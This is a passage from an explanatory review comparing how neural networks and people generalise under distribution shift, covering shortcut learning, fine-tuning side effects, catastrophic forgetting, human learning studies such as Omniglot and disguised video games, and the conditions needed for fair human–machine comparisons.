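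But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data, retraining the last layer could help the worst-affected groups while leaving the model susceptible to shortcuts. The method also requires someone to know the shortcut well enough to balance the examples, and it can't help if the encoding never developed the intended feature. In the network that Shah and colleagues analysed mathematically, the hidden layer's weights for the complex feature hardly changed from their starting values, so a retrained last layer would have had very little information about that feature to use.

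The earlier cases include both kinds of failure. In the leg-counting test, the encoders represented the number of legs, but the models mostly didn't use that information. KataGo's mistake about rings seems to arise in the encoding itself.

Models also struggle when a familiar property takes an unfamiliar value, even without a shortcut. *Visual representation learning does not generalize strongly within the same domain* describes tests of more than 2,000 models trained with 17 methods. In one kind of test, models trained on small and medium-sized objects had to judge large ones. All the models had trouble, regardless of their design or how much labelled data they had, and they did even worse on more realistic pictures. But when only one property had an unfamiliar value, the models could still judge the others about as well as before.

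A well-organised encoding may not be enough either. *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a position given by two separate coordinates. Despite this perfectly organised input, the networks often failed on new combinations of coordinates because of how their later layers processed it.

For robots, the encoding can predict much about how well a policy transfers. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 encoders on simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them to reach or push the cube. The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colours, and the policies on four of those. The policies were then tested on the other four colours, on colours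 that were also new to the encoders, on a ball instead of a cube, and on a real robot.

Many policies transferred surprisingly well, some even to the real robot without retraining. The best predictor of success was how accurately a small network could read properties such as the cube's position from the encoder's output. The researchers trained this network on pictures with some colours and tested it on pictures with others. Training a policy to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computing as this test, so the test is a practical way to choose an encoder. The result might not hold for other kinds of encoder, because those studied were all of closely related types.

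### What fine-tuning can undo

Fine-tuning can make a robust model brittle without lowering its score on the new data. Suppose a two-feature classifier has weights (3, 0), so it ignores the shortcut and classifies reversed examples correctly. A hospital then fine-tunes it on local data that contain no reversed examples. The classifier already gets every local example right, but training keeps increasing its confidence by adding weight to the two features in the proportion 1 to 5. After 200 steps of size 0.1, the weights are about (3.13, 0.63), and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong, although its accuracy on the local data has stayed at 100%.

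Real networks can also lose earlier abilities because the same weights serve many purposes, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether better-organised networks forget less. They built one network by hand to compute |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V, so that a single change could alter both sides of the V. They trained other networks to fit the same function. They then fine-tuned all the networks only on positive values of x, first towards a flatter V and then back to the original, 20 times over. They measured forgetting by the error on negative values.

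The hand-built network forgot much less than the trained ones, but only when the slope changed in several small stages and the new shape was symmetrical. When the researchers used a saw-tooth shape, the hand-built network forgot more than the trained ones.

They repeated the experiment with the Picbreeder networks, fine-tuning them on just the skull's mouth. The bred skull kept the rest of its face through 30 rounds, while the trained skull gradually degraded. Painting an X on one side of the skull, a change that didn't fit either network's structure, damaged both. Adding spare neurons to the bred network also increased forgetting, apparently because fine-tuning used them to build new features that did not follow the existing organisation.

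This is the most direct test so far of whether fractured representations have practical drawbacks, but the networks are tiny, and the experiments measure how much they forget a known picture, not how well they perform in new conditions. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the original paper on fractured representations and the one on the compression penalty, so independent tests would be valuable.

Training against one problem has also had side effects in larger systems, such as with noise training for speech commands and KataGo's defence against ring attacks. It is sensible, then, to test a fine-tuned model on the old conditions and on shifted ones as well as on the new data.

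### How the remedies work

Wider training data weaken a model's reliance on a shortcut only if they include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, like the exceptions in the two-feature example. Wider data can also include conditions the model would otherwise not have seen, as CLIP's training data included drawings.

Building objects into the representation makes it easier to separate what matters from its surroundings. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They froze 15 vision models, trained robot policies on the models' encodings, and then changed the lighting, the textures or the number of distracting objects. Among vision transformers, the best predictor of success under these changes was how closely the model's attention followed the outlines of objects, although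 the models had not been trained to do this. A preference for shape over texture did not predict success for these models.

Models developed specially for robots did well in familiar scenes but generalised less well than some ordinary image models, and the best of them ranked seventh of the 15. The link between good outlines and robustness is a correlation among a small number of models, so something else that accompanies good outlines may cause the robustness. Representing a scene as objects also does not remove every shortcut, because a model can still rely on the wrong object, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

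Reasoning at the time of use doesn't change a model's weights, but by writing out intermediate steps, the model can work out a new procedure from the instruction instead of producing the response that training linked to the scene. This could help when the encoding contains the necessary information but the model wouldn't use it if it answered directly. The robot results fit this account but don't prove it, because the reasoning model also differed from its competitors in size and training.

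Reasoning can't recover a detail that the encoding has lost, and it may repeat the mistake a direct answer would make. For example, asking vision models to check their count of an animal's legs hardly helped. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the more important gap may be in how models learn. A person can notice that two ideas are really the same and reorganise what they know without any new examples, but Kumar and colleagues see no clear equivalent in the training of language models.

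## How general human skill is and whether the comparison is fair

Most of the comparisons so far treat people as the standard that machines fail to meet. Psychologists have found mixed evidence on how far human learning carries over to new conditions. People can learn an unfamiliar letter from a single example, but long practice at one memory task does little to improve their scores on a similar one.

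### A new letter from one example

For *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. They showed 40 online participants one example of an unfamiliar letter and asked them to find the same letter among 20 drawn by someone else. The participants were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with the 95% expected from guessing.

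A convolutional network trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets had an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 3.3% for a program called BPL. BPL represents a character as a series of pen strokes and searches for the strokes most likely to have produced the picture.

Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so the researchers repeated the test after training on five alphabets instead of 30. The network's error rate rose to between 22% and 24%, while BPL's stayed close to 4%. But BPL's designers had built in the idea that letters consist of strokes and trained it on recordings of people drawing. Its success shows how much the right built-in knowledge can help, but doesn't explain how people come to have such knowledge.

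Reported error rates for later networks were much lower, often because the test was easier. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) report in *The Omniglot challenge* that one kind of network had an error rate of 13.7% on the original test, but 4.0% when the 20 letters came from different alphabets and the training set included rotated copies of letters as extra characters. These results predate today's general models, which have probably trained on most of the world's scripts and would need a different test.

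Infants can also generalise from little experience. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization and Distinguish It From Generalization in Machines?* (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) describes an experiment in which seven-month-olds learned the syllable pattern ABA and recognised it in syllables they had not heard before.

### Continuing a curve

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) asked 108 students to predict how strongly a dose of an unknown substance would arouse people. In each of 200 practice trials, one bar on the screen showed the dose, the student set a second bar to the predicted arousal, and a third bar then showed the right answer. The dose scale ran from 0 to 100, but practice covered only 30 to 70. Some students learned a straight-line relationship, some a curve that levelled off, and some a curve that rose and then fell.

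By the end of practice, the students' average error was 2.4 units on a scale of 250. It was 3.2 units for new doses within the practised range. Outside that range, they generally continued in the right direction but made much larger errors.

The curve that rose and fell was

y = 210 − (x − 50)² / 12

where x is the dose and y the arousal. At the edges of the practised range, y is about 177, and at doses of 0 and 100 it is about 2. Of the 36 students who learned this curve, two kept giving answers from the practised range. Five went beyond it only for low doses. The other 29 did so at both ends, and their answers at the two extremes averaged 63 and 81.

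Those averages are close to what a straight line would give. The curve's slope at the edge of the practised range is about 3.33, so a straight line from there would reach 177 − 30 × 3.33, or about 77. The best-fitting model works similarly, storing practised pairs and extending straight lines from them. A few students followed the true curve closely, but on average people did not find the rule.

The students also differed in whether they continued a curve or fell back on remembered answers, which seems to be a stable trait according to *Function estimation*. Averaging their results can therefore hide two quite different ways of generalising.

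People are better at combining things they have learned separately. Thalmann and Schulz describe participants who learned two patterns of rewards, one linear and one repeating, and were remarkably accurate on their first attempt at the sum of the two. The robot arm that had practised rotating a carrot and moving a banana couldn't make the comparable step of rotating the banana.

### Games with the familiar clues removed

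In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people's speed in a new game depends on prior knowledge. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They told players only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

The researchers then redrew the game in several ways, leaving its layout and shortest route unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version.

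| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
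| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Real objects hidden among identical-looking blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues removed together | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. So many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average therefore probably understates that version's difficulty.

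The redrawn games might simply have looked more complicated. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Disguising the objects, hiding them or filling the empty space made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because a convolutional network, by design, tends to treat similar patterns alike.

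Several of these changes therefore made the task much harder for people without making it harder for the agent, so people would count as brittle if the agent were the standard.

Prior knowledge of what things look like doesn't explain most of the human advantage. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones, while the agent needed about 4 million in each case. Even with the disguised pictures, the agent needed about 600 times as many inputs as people did. People still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left and that games have goals. Turning the larger game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised people's average time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the keys.

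Such knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, because reaching her ended the game. An agent making random moves collected almost four times as much reward. Like the agent that ran past the coin, the players pursued a goal that had usually been right before, although they had no indication there was more to find.

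### Skills tied to a place or an angle

With practice, people get better at seeing very small differences, such as a slight tilt in a pattern. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* cites decades of evidence that the improvement is specific to the angle and the part of the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye) that were trained. In *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, Le Dantec and Seitz (2012) trained people to find targets at 24 places in the visual field. The participants later did significantly better at those places than at 12 others.

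How people train affects how specific their skill becomes. *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning* links narrow learning to long practice at the limit of what people can see. It also cites experiments in which learning at one position largely carried over to another if people had seen the pattern at the second position during an unrelated task. Variety in training can broaden what is learned, as it does with CoinRun's training levels.

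One group of theories holds that practice leaves the early visual neurons unchanged and alters only how a later stage weighs their signals. The last section placed some network failures at that later stage too.

A more familiar example is that people recognise upside-down faces much less well than upright ones, even though turning a photograph upside down keeps every detail. Inversion also impairs recognition of faces more than recognition of most other objects. Nearly all the faces a person sees are upright, so experience probably plays a large part, though psychologists disagree about how much of face recognition is inborn.

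### Chess positions and memory training

In experiments in the early 1970s, chess players saw a position from a real game for a few seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. Good amateurs put about half the pieces back correctly, and beginners about a third. When the same pieces were on random squares, everyone from beginner to master recalled only three or four pieces.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that strong players generally still recalled random positions better than weaker players, though their advantage was much smaller than on positions from real games. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, also looked at music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts recalled more random material than novices in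 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. Squaring these figures suggests that expertise accounts for roughly 8% to 17% of the differences in recall.

Random chess positions are a poor test of brittleness because they remove most of the structure an expert could use. Two other changes keep that structure but still impair recall. Gobet and Simon found that players recalled mirror-image positions less well, which suggests that they remember particular groups of pieces on particular squares. In another experiment, 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, recalled positions much less well when the pieces stood at the corners of the squares instead of in the middle. However, these tests measured short-term memory, and a grandmaster could presumably still play well from either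 kind of board.

Brain training gives the clearest evidence of weak transfer. Thalmann and Schulz cite a study in which people improved greatly at a working-memory task (holding and updating information for a short time) but did not improve at very similar tasks they had not practised. A review of many such studies found no gain on intelligence tests. This was somewhat surprising, because people with better working memory also tend to reason better. Thalmann and Schulz think transfer depends on whether two tasks share a representation. For example, knowing musical notes helps with both the flute and the piano.

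But failing to transfer a skill is different from losing it. After memory training, people do about as well on an untrained task as they did before, and a chess master shown randomly placed pieces still recalls at least as many as a beginner does. Some of the Atari agents, however, lost everything they had learned and scored zero.

A comparison with rats comes closer to showing a true failure of human generalisation. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment in which people and rats learned to sort pictures into two categories. One grouping depended on a single feature, while the other had no simple rule and required weighing two features together. Both species learned both groupings equally well. On new pictures, the rats did about as well with either grouping, but people did substantially worse with the two-feature one.

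People also tend to treat curves as straight lines, as DeLosh's students did, and find it hard to stop relying on a feature that used to matter. This resembles the simplicity bias of neural networks, although a rule that is simple for a person may not be simple for a network.

### How much experience each learner has had

A common objection to comparing people with machines is that a person has a lifetime of experience and a network has one dataset. The table gives a rough estimate of the difference, assuming that a 20-year-old has been awake for 16 hours a day and that each eye movement, about three a second, supplies a new picture.

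| Skill | A machine's training | A person's experience by age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 1.3 million photographs for an ImageNet network, about 400 million for CLIP | About 1.3 billion glances |
| Transcribing speech | 680,000 hours for the first Whisper | At most 117,000 waking hours, including silence |
| Playing one Atari game | About 926 hours of that game | Under half an hour of that game, after 117,000 waking hours of everything else |

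The objection is strong for networks trained only on ImageNet. In about a week at this rate, a person sees as many images as ImageNet contains. However, most of those glances show the same few rooms and people, and hardly any come with a label. ImageNet also has about 1,200 photographs per category, far more than a person needs to learn what a goldfish is.

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, more than anyone could hear by the age of 20. Someone who hears three hours of speech a day would have heard about 22,000 hours by then. The medium-sized Whisper model made most of its gains with roughly that much audio, but it also needed a transcript of every hour, which no child gets.

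Whether the comparison is fair for games depends on what counts as experience. The agents had about 2,000 times as much practice at the game as the volunteers, but the volunteers already knew about balls, walls and enemies. Some of this knowledge appears very early. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that two-month-old infants expect objects to move as connected wholes, and that infants begin grouping things by similarity between three and five months. In their disguised games, people's play suffered most when they couldn't use the knowledge that develops earliest.

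Unequal experience helps explain why a machine is brittle, but the machine is still brittle. A hospital needs to know whether a network will work on its scanner, however little data the network was trained on. Unequal experience is a stronger objection to the conclusion that machines are worse learners than humans, since that conclusion depends on what each had to learn from.

### Practice, time and pay

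Human participants often receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models take the same test zero-shot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such differences can hide what a model is able to do. It distinguishes competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. For example, a language model may fail a test because it can't produce the required answer format, yet assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

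A comparison can also underestimate people. In the letter test, Lake and colleagues didn't tell participants to hurry, but the participants answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy. Their 4.5% error rate is therefore an upper limit on human error, as the 2019 review points out, so BPL's 3.3% doesn't show that it is better than a person who is trying hard.

The studies in earlier sections have similar problems. Brief viewing times for distorted pictures put people at a disadvantage, while unlimited replays in one noise experiment gave them an advantage.

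Testing people and networks under more equal conditions can change the result. In one study, researchers cropped pictures more and more tightly until recognition failed, and found a difference between people and networks. When Funke and colleagues repeated the comparison with crops chosen to suit the networks as well as people, the difference did not hold.

The choice of participants matters as much as their number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a claim about ordinary human ability, but for reading X-rays the relevant people are radiologists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, and any differences between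 the human and AI tests. These details would have made several human baselines in earlier sections much easier to judge.

### Tests chosen because people pass them

ARC-AGI-3 includes only games that at least two people finished, and brittleness, as defined here, covers only changes that people cope with. Tests chosen this way can't show that people generalise better overall, because they leave out the changes that trouble people more than machines. A test made of disguised platform games, inverted faces and categories without a simple rule would rank people and machines very differently.

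Testing networks on changes that people handle easily is still reasonable for the narrower purpose of deciding whether a machine can take over a person's task. The changes a person handles without noticing are the ones most likely to cause failures that nobody expects. It is useful to know that moving a letter in an image changes a network's diagnosis, even if the network handles some other alteration better than radiologists do.

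Researchers comparing general ability need tests that are not built around human strengths. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points to work that borrows methods from the study of animals, where psychologists have long had to design tasks without assuming the subject thinks like a person. The rat experiment is a good example of what these methods can reveal.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

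A fair comparison first requires a clear claim. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) distinguishes comparisons that measure whether a machine has reached human-level performance from those that test whether it perceives things as people do. Equal accuracy could establish the first, but establishing the second also requires comparing the mistakes that machines and people make.

Thalmann and Schulz add that researchers should define the ability and say how they will measure it, use tasks from several domains, and choose tasks that are new to every person and model tested. Novelty is as hard to guarantee for people as for commercial models. People may recognise a ladder or a key in a game they have never played, so newly invented objects are safer than rearranged familiar ones.

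People and machines should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends. They also need the same information, which is harder to arrange. For example, the message that told Freeway players the cars had stopped would be useless to an agent that receives only pixels. Time limits can't be identical because a second of computing has no exact human equivalent, but researchers can report results for both short and long limits.

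Both groups should take the ordinary test as well as the altered one. If the same people take both, half should start with the altered version so that practice and tiredness don't affect the scores on only one version.

People keep learning during a test, while a network's weights usually stay fixed, so researchers can report people's first attempts separately and compare those with the network's zero-shot score. To compare learning, they can give both the same amount of new practice and plot how their scores improve. Researchers can't give a person and a network the same prior experience, but they can report what each had and, as with the five-alphabet test, check how much the result changes when the network has less.
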